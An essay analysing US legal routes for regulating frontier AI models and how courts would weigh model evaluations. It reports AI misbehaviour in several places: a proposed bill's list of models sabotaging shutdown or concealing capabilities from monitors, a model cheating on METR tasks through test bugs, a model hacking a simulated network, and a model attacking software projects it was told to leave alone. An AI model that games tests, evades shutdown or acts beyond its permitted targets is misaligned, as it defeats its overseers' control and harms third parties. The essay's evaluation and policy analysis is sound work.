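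Export controls can reach American developers, as Anthropic found in June. Before requiring a licence, Commerce must judge that the requirement serves national security or foreign policy. Its best argument for using this power over a release is that foreigners can use a model within minutes of a company putting it online. The main argument against is that Congress gave Commerce control over exports, and a sale from one American to another is not an export. The government could get around that limit by attaching conditions to a licence. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), White House officials at first told WIRED that Anthropic could re-release its models only if it guaranteed that nobody could get past the guardrails on any of its frontier models. Such a condition has more to do with product safety than with exports.

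Consumer protection law applies to both foreign and American companies that sell to Americans. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, the FTC can act against a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. It can also act against deceptive claims, which are those that would mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. The FTC's strongest case would be against a developer that advertised safeguards it did not have. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue the hotel company Wyndham for weak data security, which supports using the unfairness power against a company that carelessly exposes customers to hackers.

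The FTC would find it harder to stop a release on the ground that criminals might use the model against strangers. The agency would need evidence that injury was likely, and the benefits to millions of ordinary customers would weigh in the developer's favour. Any order would also have to be specific. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order that required the medical laboratory LabMD to run a "reasonable" data-security programme, because the company could not tell what it had to do. An order to make a model "reasonably safe" would have the same problem.

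### A bill to let Homeland Security order shutdowns

These general powers do not cover an American company that runs a dangerous model for American customers and has told them nothing false. On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced a bill to fill part of that gap. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that it would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. If Congress passed it, a developer could no longer argue that officials had read this power into vague statutory language, and the dispute would instead be about whether the new law's conditions applied.

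The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if developing it took more than $100 million worth of computing power and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Homeland Security would have to require these companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users or shut the system down. In an emergency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

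The secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. This could be:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
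- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Some of these conditions are very broad. Only the condition on unintended conduct requires deaths or financial damage. The loss-of-control condition, read literally, could cover a customer-service agent that pursues a harmless goal nobody gave it, although the proportionality requirement should rule out a shutdown. Concealment would be hard to prove, because officials would have to show that the system had hidden something from its monitors.

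The bill is narrow in other respects. An incident does not count if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so a CAISI evaluation could not trigger an emergency order. The revenue condition could also exempt the newest models. If a court treated each model as a separate system, a flagship released in March would have no revenue from the previous calendar year, so its developer would be exempt from the emergency power until at least the following January. Homeland Security could avoid this by treating a whole product line as one system or by changing the definitions, which the bill would require it to update by rule every year.

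The bill might not even have covered the incident that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Homeland Security could reply that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and that an agent attacking another company has left that environment. The unreleased model would still be a problem, because the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others.

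A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could then petition the D.C. Circuit, but only within 60 days of the original order. This would remove the finality problem that blocks suits over published evaluations. The U.S. House text does not set a standard of review, so the judges would probably use the APA's ordinary tests. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. The maximum for other violations would be $2 million a day.

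A developer could still bring constitutional claims, such as that Congress had handed over its lawmaking power without enough guidance. That claim would almost certainly fail. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court asked only whether Congress had made clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority, and a list of incidents makes both clear.

Supporters argue that voluntary promises are not enough. A statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office points out that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems when something goes wrong. Critics doubt that the government would use the power well. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that officials were "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law to stop a cyber intrusion immediately (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). He also feared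 that companies would do no more than meet the government's minimum standard. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants the companies to control the switch, according to FOX 13 Seattle (*Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*, 2026).

The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive on January 3. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reported that Republican Representative Brett Guthrie also supported a kill switch and hoped for AI legislation before January 3. If the bill doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will then be in a stronger position, since House Democrats elected him caucus chair in November and their party won both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026),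 in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. President Trump could still veto the bill.

### State laws and attempts to displace them

State frontier AI laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The attorney general enforces the law through civil suits for up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois SB 315 is the first state measure to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026). In all three states, the government must generally prove a violation in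 court before it can collect a penalty.

This puts the developer in a much better position than a Homeland Security order would. The state has to start the case and prove it, and the developer can usually keep selling its model in the meantime. The state usually doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous, because a missed reporting deadline is a violation even if the model is harmless. The model's actual risks could become an issue under SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A court might then have to decide how dangerous the model was without an agency's finding to defer to. Developers may also challenge disclosure duties on free-speech grounds.

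The Trump administration has tried to stop states from passing and enforcing such laws. The President signed an order on December 11, 2025 that led to an AI Litigation Task Force (AI Law Wiki, 2026). An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. Political pressure can work faster than litigation. In February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's frontier AI bill, which had passed a House committee without dissent. The bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

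Congress can displace state laws directly, and members of both parties have proposed doing so. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June, would have suspended state laws on AI model development, including those in California, New York and Illinois, for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers opposed the suspension and warned that companies would use it in court to attack other state protections. The draft led to the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, which would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

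Those are the main duties in the three state laws, so the FRONTIER Act as introduced could leave those states' attorneys general with little to enforce. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a different approach, which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal rules do. A week later she had not released the bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, who is drafting his own bill, has said he would reject one that stops states from going further than the federal standard.

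## How much evidence an agency needs

An agency with clear legal authority over a model can still lose in court if it has too little evidence or does not explain how the evidence supports its finding. The rules on how much evidence is enough come mostly from older disputes about cars, chemicals and nuclear waste, and from recent cases about the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

### The duty to give adequate reasons

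The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to fit new cars with either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. In 1981, under a new president, its road-safety agency cancelled the order. Manufacturers were planning to use automatic belts in almost every car, and the agency thought drivers would detach them. The Court held that the cancellation was arbitrary and capricious because doubts about detachable belts did not explain why the agency had never considered requiring airbags.

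The Court listed four failings that normally make a decision arbitrary. A developer would need to prove only one of them:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. Officials might call a model a security risk because they dislike its developer's prices.
- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. Officials might ban a model because it could leak data over the internet, and never discuss the departments that run it offline.
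- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence. Officials might report that a model resists shutdown when their own logs show that it complied every time.
- Its explanation is so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it. Officials might predict that a model that can't write working code will disable the power grid.

An agency can act without being certain. In *State Farm* the Supreme Court accepted that officials must use their judgement when the data don't settle a question, as often happens. But it said an agency cannot justify a decision just by citing "substantial uncertainty". The agency has to explain why the uncertainty supports the choice it made. If officials write only that nobody knows what a new model might do, their reason would support restricting the model or leaving it alone equally well.

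All nine justices agreed about the airbags, but they split five to four over the agency's treatment of the belts. Justice Rehnquist wrote for the four, who thought a change of administration was a good reason to reassess a policy's costs and benefits (Pierce, 2026). A new president's officials can therefore decide to tolerate less risk from AI than their predecessors did, so long as they address the evidence already in the record. In *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Pierce urges the Court to keep a strong version of that duty.

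### Substantial evidence

Courts apply the substantial-evidence test to an agency's factual findings. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a case about disability benefits, the Supreme Court said the threshold "is not high". Suppose two laboratories find that a model can break into a simulated company network and a third finds that it can't. The agency may believe the first two even if the judge finds the third more convincing, but it may not ignore the third. Since *Universal Camera v. NLRB* (1951), courts have had to consider the evidence against an agency's finding as well as the evidence for it.

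The substantial-evidence test governs formal hearings and any decision for which Congress has specified it, and arbitrary-and-capricious review covers the rest. The choice rarely matters on questions of fact. In 1984 Antonin Scalia, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, wrote that the two tests require the same amount of factual support. In *Dickinson v. Zurko* (1999), the Supreme Court compared the substantial-evidence test with the supposedly stricter one that appeals courts use to review a trial judge's findings. It found no case in which a court had admitted that the choice between those two tests changed the result.

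However, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, thinks Congress wrote "substantial evidence" into the law on consumer-product bans because it wanted judges to review the evidence more strictly than they would under the arbitrary-and-capricious test. A developer that can choose where to sue might therefore do better there, if the statute contains those words. Arbitrary-and-capricious review is still broader in one way, because it also covers the agency's policy choices and the alternatives it overlooked. In *State Farm*, for example, the agency lost even though the carmakers' plans were not in dispute.

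### Reasons that arrive too late

A court can uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave at the time. This is the *Chenery* rule, named after a 1940s dispute over shares that a utility company's managers bought while they were reorganising it. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to give the managers the full benefit of those shares because of court-made rules about managers' duties. In 1943 the Supreme Court decided that those rules did not support the order, and it refused to consider other grounds that might have. The Commission then issued the same order based on its own experience of reorganisations, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

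The same thing could happen to an AI developer. If an agency restricts a model because of its hacking skills and a court finds the evidence for them inadequate, the government's lawyers can't defend the restriction with worrying biology results, even if those results were already in the agency's file. But the agency can withdraw the decision and make a new one based on the biology results, and the developer would have to start its challenge again.

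### Acting on a risk that nobody has proved

Findings about frontier AI risks are often predictions of future harm. Courts have reviewed this kind of finding before, and how much proof they require depends heavily on the wording of the statute.

The Clean Air Act let EPA control a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health. In 1973 EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. Manufacturers of lead additives objected that EPA had not proved that lead from exhaust fumes made anyone ill, which was hard because people also absorb lead from food, water and paint. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) the D.C. Circuit upheld the order by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that a danger is a risk of harm, so an agency can act before the harm occurs. The worse the possible harm, the less likely it has to be to justify action. EPA could also draw conclusions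 from incomplete studies and preliminary data, as long as it rationally explained how it reached them.

That reasoning favors a government that fears catastrophe from AI. If a model might help someone start an epidemic, even a small probability could justify action under a statute worded like the Clean Air Act. The dissenters in *Ethyl* thought the evidence did not support EPA's finding, and a developer would make the same objection to a finding based on a series of guesses about what criminals might do with its model.

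The other case that governments would rely on is *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanent underground storage of nuclear waste would release no radiation, although no such store had been built. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the instruction, holding that judges must generally be "at their most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The Court also gave weight to the Commission's open discussion of the uncertainties and its limited use of the assumption. The Commission was playing a risk down, so the deference that developers face now would also apply to campaigners who sue an agency for certifying a frontier model as safe.

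The main authority on the other side is the Benzene case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Benzene is an industrial solvent that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit for workers' exposure from 10 parts per million to 1. Most of its evidence of leukaemia came from workers who had breathed much more than 10 parts per million. OSHA justified the new limit with a policy of assuming that no level of a carcinogen is safe unless industry proves otherwise.

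The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the limit. Justice Stevens's lead opinion, parts of which lacked a majority, required OSHA to show that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million more likely than not posed a significant risk to health. According to the Court's syllabus, OSHA had avoided its own responsibility and exceeded its power by making industry prove that a safe level existed. As examples, Stevens wrote that nobody could reasonably call a risk significant if drinking chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from cancer, but a reasonable person might well do so if regularly breathing petrol fumes carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death.

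Even under this test, OSHA did not need to calculate an exact probability, and it could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* summarises Chief Justice Burger's view that the government has wide discretion to decide which risks are significant once it has properly considered the facts, but should avoid sweeping rules when it has little evidence of danger. Officials would be repeating OSHA's argument if they reasoned that an AI model is dangerous because it is powerful, and that nobody has shown how much power is safe.

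Three years later, the Consumer Product Safety Commission lost a case in which it had estimated the risk numerically. It had banned urea-formaldehyde foam, an insulation that gave off formaldehyde gas, from homes and schools. It based its estimate of the cancer risk on an experiment on rats. According to CPSC's *Formaldehyde Study From National Academy Of Sciences*, 20% of the laboratory rats had developed a form of nasal cancer after 18 months. The Commission combined the experiment's final results with measurements of gas in people's homes and predicted up to 51 extra cancers for every million people living with the foam.

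In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the Fifth Circuit found that the Commission did not have substantial evidence of the risk from formaldehyde foam insulation. The key figure came from a single group of 240 rats, 103 of which developed tumours at a concentration far higher than people breathe at home. If 20 more or 20 fewer rats had developed tumours, the predicted risk would have changed drastically. Many of the home measurements came from houses whose occupants had already complained, so they did not represent ordinary insulated homes. The Commission asked the court to reconsider, alleging factual and legal errors and citing several years of staff investigation and extensive testimony from scientists and victims. The court refused in June 1983.

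International cancer experts later classified formaldehyde as a cause of cancer in humans. The ruling addressed whether the Commission's data could support so precise an estimate, not whether the foam was harmless. An agency that claims a model would raise the yearly chance of a serious cyberattack from 4% to 7% would invite the same challenge to its figures. The agency might be safer describing a credible route to harm and admitting that it can't measure the odds, if the statute doesn't require more.

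### Two recent Supreme Court cases

In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court closely examined EPA's reasoning for a plan to reduce ozone pollution that drifted across state borders from 23 states. Before the case reached the justices, lower courts had blocked a step that the plan depended on in 12 of those states. EPA had chosen its pollution controls by weighing costs against results for the whole group. Critics had asked whether the same controls would make sense for fewer states, and five justices thought EPA had probably not answered them properly. They suspended the plan while the litigation continued. Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, replied that nothing showed the number of states had affected EPA's calculation.

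The Court demanded much less of the agency in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). Federal officials had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah, after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the approval, ruling that the study had not adequately examined the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Kavanaugh told judges not to micromanage an agency's choices about how much to study, and cited *Baltimore Gas* on deference to scientific predictions.

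*Seven County* concerned a law that requires agencies to study environmental effects but does not tell them what to decide, so it may carry less weight where a statute requires a finding of danger. *Ohio* was only a preliminary ruling. The two cases suggest that a developer is more likely to succeed by showing that officials ignored a specific objection than by arguing that they should have run more tests. If a developer tells the agency in writing that the agency's testers used an outdated version of the model, the agency needs to respond, but it probably doesn't need to test every version on every task.

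### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Judges say they will defer even more to an agency when it acts for national security reasons. Chinese technology companies have tested how much this deference helps the government by suing over Pentagon decisions to list them as military companies. These cases are a good guide to disputes about AI because in each one officials inferred danger from a company's business links and from technology with both civilian and military uses.

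The Pentagon put the smartphone maker Xiaomi on an earlier version of the list in January 2021, under a 1998 law. The law covered companies owned by, controlled by or "affiliated with" the Chinese military or a government ministry, and companies owned or controlled by an affiliate of the Chinese defence industry. The listing would have stopped Americans from investing in Xiaomi. The Pentagon cited two facts in a two-page memo explaining its decision. Xiaomi planned to invest heavily in 5G and AI, which the Pentagon considered essential to modern warfare, and its chief executive, Lei Jun, had received an award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics" from a ministry that helps bring civilian technology into the military.

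In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia acknowledged that national security calls for heightened deference but still found the evidence inadequate. The Pentagon had listed Xiaomi as a Chinese military company because it invested in 5G and AI and its founder had received a Chinese state award. Every big phone company was investing in those technologies, so the same reasoning could put almost any Chinese technology company on the list, and might even reach American companies with Chinese subsidiaries. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award since 2004, including the heads of companies that made chilli sauce and infant formula. The judge also found that the Pentagon's memo misquoted the statute and never explained how the two facts met its criteria. He read "affiliated" to require common ownership or control, which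 Xiaomi did not have with the Chinese state.

The judge suspended the listing in March 2021, and the government stopped contesting the case. The court received a proposed final order in May (*Xiaomi Corporation v. U.S. Department of Defense*, 2021). Xiaomi announced its removal from the list on May 26, according to *US judge’s halt to Pentagon's 'military company' label on WuXi AppTec* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

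The drone maker DJI had a harder case because Congress had by then written a broader law. Section 1260H of the 2021 defence act covers companies that knowingly receive Chinese government help through science and technology programmes started by the country's military planning apparatus, even without any common ownership. In September 2025 a trial judge, Paul Friedman, upheld DJI's listing. ChannelNews' *DJI Loses US Court Battle Over Pentagon Blacklist* reported that he rejected the Pentagon's claims that Chinese ministries directly controlled DJI, but found that the company's drones had substantial military uses, regardless of its policies against such uses.

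DJI appealed and won part of its case on August 14, 2026. But in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's evidence that DJI received government help. A planning agency with links to China's military leadership had recognised DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", one of 1,636. The Pentagon relied on a news article reporting that such centres enjoy tax breaks and cash subsidies of 5 million to 15 million yuan. DJI objected that the article showed only that it was eligible for these benefits. The court thought it reasonable to infer that DJI took them, since the article also described its long history of seeking other subsidies. DJI's lawyers asserted that it had never received help through the scheme, but they had no evidence to rebut the article.

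DJI won on a different point. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon also had to find that DJI "contributes" to the Chinese defence industry. The Pentagon's report had a section on this, but officials had blacked out all but the heading. Judge Friedman had upheld the finding without reading the secret version, relying on the government's legal arguments and facts from elsewhere in the report. Garcia called this a straightforward violation of the *Chenery* principle, because nobody could tell whether the Pentagon had relied on those facts. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to examine the classified reasons.

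DJI stays on the list in the meantime. The Pentagon listed it again in June 2026, partly for new reasons, and Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban* points out that winning the old case would not affect the new listing.

DJI also complained that the Pentagon had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which it said had the same status from the Chinese government. The court rejected this partly because the Pentagon had never considered those companies and didn't have to investigate every similar business before listing one. An AI developer might do better with this argument because CAISI tests rival models side by side. If an agency bans one model and approves another with the same test results, it will have considered both and will need to explain why it treated them differently.

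A week before the DJI ruling, the Pentagon lost another case on the facts. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the listing of a large Chinese drug-research company on August 7. The Pentagon's one-sentence justification included a claim that the Chinese state indirectly owned the company. According to The National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update* (2026), officials had cited a "5.32% stake", but that figure was the share of a state-linked fund's portfolio invested in WuXi. The fund owned closer to 0.001% of the company. The Pentagon took WuXi off the list in November, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026). The official notice, quoted in Zhang's *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*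 (2026), leaves open the possibility of listing it again.

In all three cases, deference gave the Pentagon room to draw inferences from facts, but it still needed facts and had to give reasons. Xiaomi's and DJI's cases ended differently at least as much because of the wording of the two laws. The weakness that undermined the Xiaomi memo is not limited to cases against Chinese companies, since the California judge in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) described the government's record against Anthropic as "slim".

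### Who has to prove the risk

A developer that sues always has to persuade the judge that the agency acted unlawfully. Congress decides in the statute who must prove what in the agency's own proceeding. Under a law that prohibits dangerous products, the agency must normally show the danger, as OSHA had to. If the law requires a license, the applicant must show that its product meets the standard, and the agency can refuse because the evidence is missing.

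*FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) shows how much this helps an agency. Federal law requires a company with a new tobacco product to show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". Two companies applied to sell e-cigarette liquids in sweet and fruity flavours. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused because the companies had no strong evidence that these flavours helped adult smokers more than tobacco flavour did, a benefit that might have offset the flavours' appeal to teenagers. The companies argued that the FDA had changed its mind about what evidence it wanted after they had applied. The Fifth Circuit agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned its decision, finding the refusals consistent enough with the FDA's earlier guidance. The justices sent the case back for the Fifth Circuit to decide whether it mattered that the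 FDA had called marketing plans important and then not looked at the companies' plans.

The FDA did not have to prove that the flavours would harm anyone. A hypothetical AI case shows why that matters. Suppose an agency gives a model named Kestrel 200 questions about why a virus experiment has failed. Kestrel answers 120 correctly, while professional virologists average 80. Nobody has tested whether an amateur with Kestrel's help could do the laboratory work, but the agency finds that releasing Kestrel could help an amateur make a dangerous virus.

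Suppose first that a licensing law forbids the release of a model until the developer shows that releasing it would not significantly increase the risk of a biological attack. The agency refuses permission because there has been no trial with beginners. The agency would probably win in court, because the test score is a sensible reason for concern and the missing trial is a gap in the developer's case. The developer's best hope would be a procedural failing, such as if the agency had told applicants that they didn't need such a trial, or had received the results of one and not read them.

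Now suppose the law lets the agency ban a model only if it finds that the model presents a significant risk of mass casualties. The same missing trial now weakens the agency's case. A high score on written questions does not show that beginners can handle viruses, and a ban based on the score alone would probably fail under the reasoning in the Benzene case. The agency could strengthen its case with evidence from biologists that failed experiments usually stop amateurs, and with a reasoned explanation of why Kestrel's answers would get them past that point. If Congress had instead used words like "will endanger", as in *Ethyl*, the agency could act on weaker evidence because the possible harm is so severe.

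Supporters of licensing argue that the developer should have to prove safety because it knows the model best, can run the necessary tests and profits from the release. They add that if the government has to prove danger instead, the proof may come only after someone has died. Opponents answer that nobody can rule out every danger in a product with millions of uses, and that an official who fears blame can always ask for another study. These arguments are for Congress to weigh. Among existing powers over frontier models, export controls come closest to licensing, because the developer has to apply for permission.

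## What tests of AI models can prove to a court

Whichever side has to prove the risk, the main evidence about a frontier model will usually be a model evaluation, and few laws define what makes an evaluation good. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose models. Only six are in binding law, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model. One of the two is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which calls for "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act gives little guidance on what that involves, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out.

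No U.S. federal statute sets a standard for testing frontier models, so judges would apply general rules. In an ordinary federal trial, a judge can exclude expert evidence if the method behind it is unreliable. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges have asked whether anyone has tested the method, how often it gives wrong answers and whether other specialists accept it. A judge who reviews an agency's decision does not normally screen the evidence this way. An agency can therefore use a new and disputed test, and the argument in court will be about whether the results support the agency's conclusions.

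### From a test score to a finding

In December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's research systems in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If an American agency relied on this result to find that GPT-6.2 Astra "endangers critical infrastructure", and restricted the model under a statute that uses those words, OpenAI could object to several steps in the agency's reasoning.

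The test task may not match the words of the statute. Zero Energy represents a small, fictional commercial research company with no cloud services or real users, and a power station has different equipment. OpenAI would argue that the agency measured one danger and concluded that a different one existed, and so never made the finding that the statute requires. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) discusses it for AI systems that judge people, such as one that forecasts how long a job applicant will stay. An employer who treats a low forecast as proof of laziness makes the same kind of error, because the system didn't measure laziness.

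The agency must also have tested the version of the model that it restricts. Results can differ a lot within one product family: GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4. If the agency restricted a smaller Astra model that nobody had tested, OpenAI could object that there was no evidence about that product, which is one of the easiest objections for a judge to follow.

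The tools and safeguards matter because UK AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security staff. A mistake in the set-up also initially gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models still had no login credentials. An agency that left all this out would have failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. It could answer that it wanted to know what would happen if the safeguards failed, but it would then need evidence that they might fail, such as a jailbreak like the disputed one behind the June export controls on Anthropic.

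Zero Energy is simple to score because a run succeeds if the model recovers a particular administrator's credential and fails otherwise. An unrelated fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs, but counting that run as a failure would hardly change the result. Scoring is harder when a model can reach the right answer by breaking the rules. If an agency doesn't explain why it chose one scoring rule over another, a challenger can object that the choice was arbitrary.

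GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is evidence of a large change between OpenAI's own models, but it is not evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is more dangerous than a current model from Google or Anthropic. If the agency had similar results for a rival model and took no action against it, OpenAI could complain of unequal treatment.

The agency's last step is to connect the simulation to real harm. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's security design. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. OpenAI would quote both remarks and argue, as industry did in the Benzene case, that the agency had assumed a significant risk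 instead of showing one. But Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The agency could build on that with evidence about how well infrastructure companies defend themselves.

### Three figures from one test

A dispute about scoring can completely change a test result. In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids.

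METR worked out the estimate in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | none given |

A hypothetical example shows why the figures differ so much. A model tries ten long tasks, completes two within the rules, cheats on three and fails five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if cheating counts as success, and 29% (two of seven) if the tester excludes the three cheated attempts. Changes like these on the longest tasks shift the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

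METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test suite were designed to take 16 hours or more, so the suite provided little support for an estimate of 71 hours, let alone 270. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

If a statute let an agency restrict any model "able to carry out a week's software work without supervision", and the agency took that to mean 40 hours, it could defensibly rely on the 11.3-hour figure and decline to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol. It would explain that METR normally counts cheating as failure, so nobody invented the rule to suit this result, and that a model that steals an answer has not carried out the work. It could add that METR believed the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores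 and the long-term trend. It should also admit that the interval reaches 40 hours and explain why it still chose not to act.

Suppose the agency restricts the model and states in its order only that "independent testers measured a time horizon of over 270 hours". The figure is real, but the agency omits that METR's usual method gave 11.3 hours and that METR trusted neither number. A court would probably find the order arbitrary under *State Farm* because the agency ignored contrary evidence in its own file.

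The scoring dispute would matter less if the statute set the limit at eight hours. All three estimates are above eight, although the lowest interval starts at five. When evidence supports only a range of values, Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the proposed action would be justified throughout that range. Action under an eight-hour limit nearly passes this check, while action under a 40-hour limit clearly fails it.

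The agency might instead treat the cheating as the danger, if its statute covered models that break their instructions. It would then need to compare cheating rates across models. The Decoder reported that in UK AISI's cyber tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs and the older GPT-5.4 in 14.1%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models, at 7.8%. If the agency singled out GPT-5.6 Sol as unusually dishonest, it would have to explain why METR's comparison was better evidence than UK AISI's.

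### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), UK AISI's September report, measured what the model tends to do, whereas Zero Energy and METR's test measured what models can do. UK AISI put models in simulated hacking contests in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. The instructions listed the networks the model was allowed to attack, and the internet was not among them. Other AI models simulated everything the tested model interacted with, including the people, so the attacks could not hurt anyone. UK AISI turned off the cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity. It ran each scenario five times and recorded how often the model tried to put malicious code into an outside software project.

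Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports such attacks at a rate of 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports none for GPT-5.5, which faced a smaller set of scenarios.

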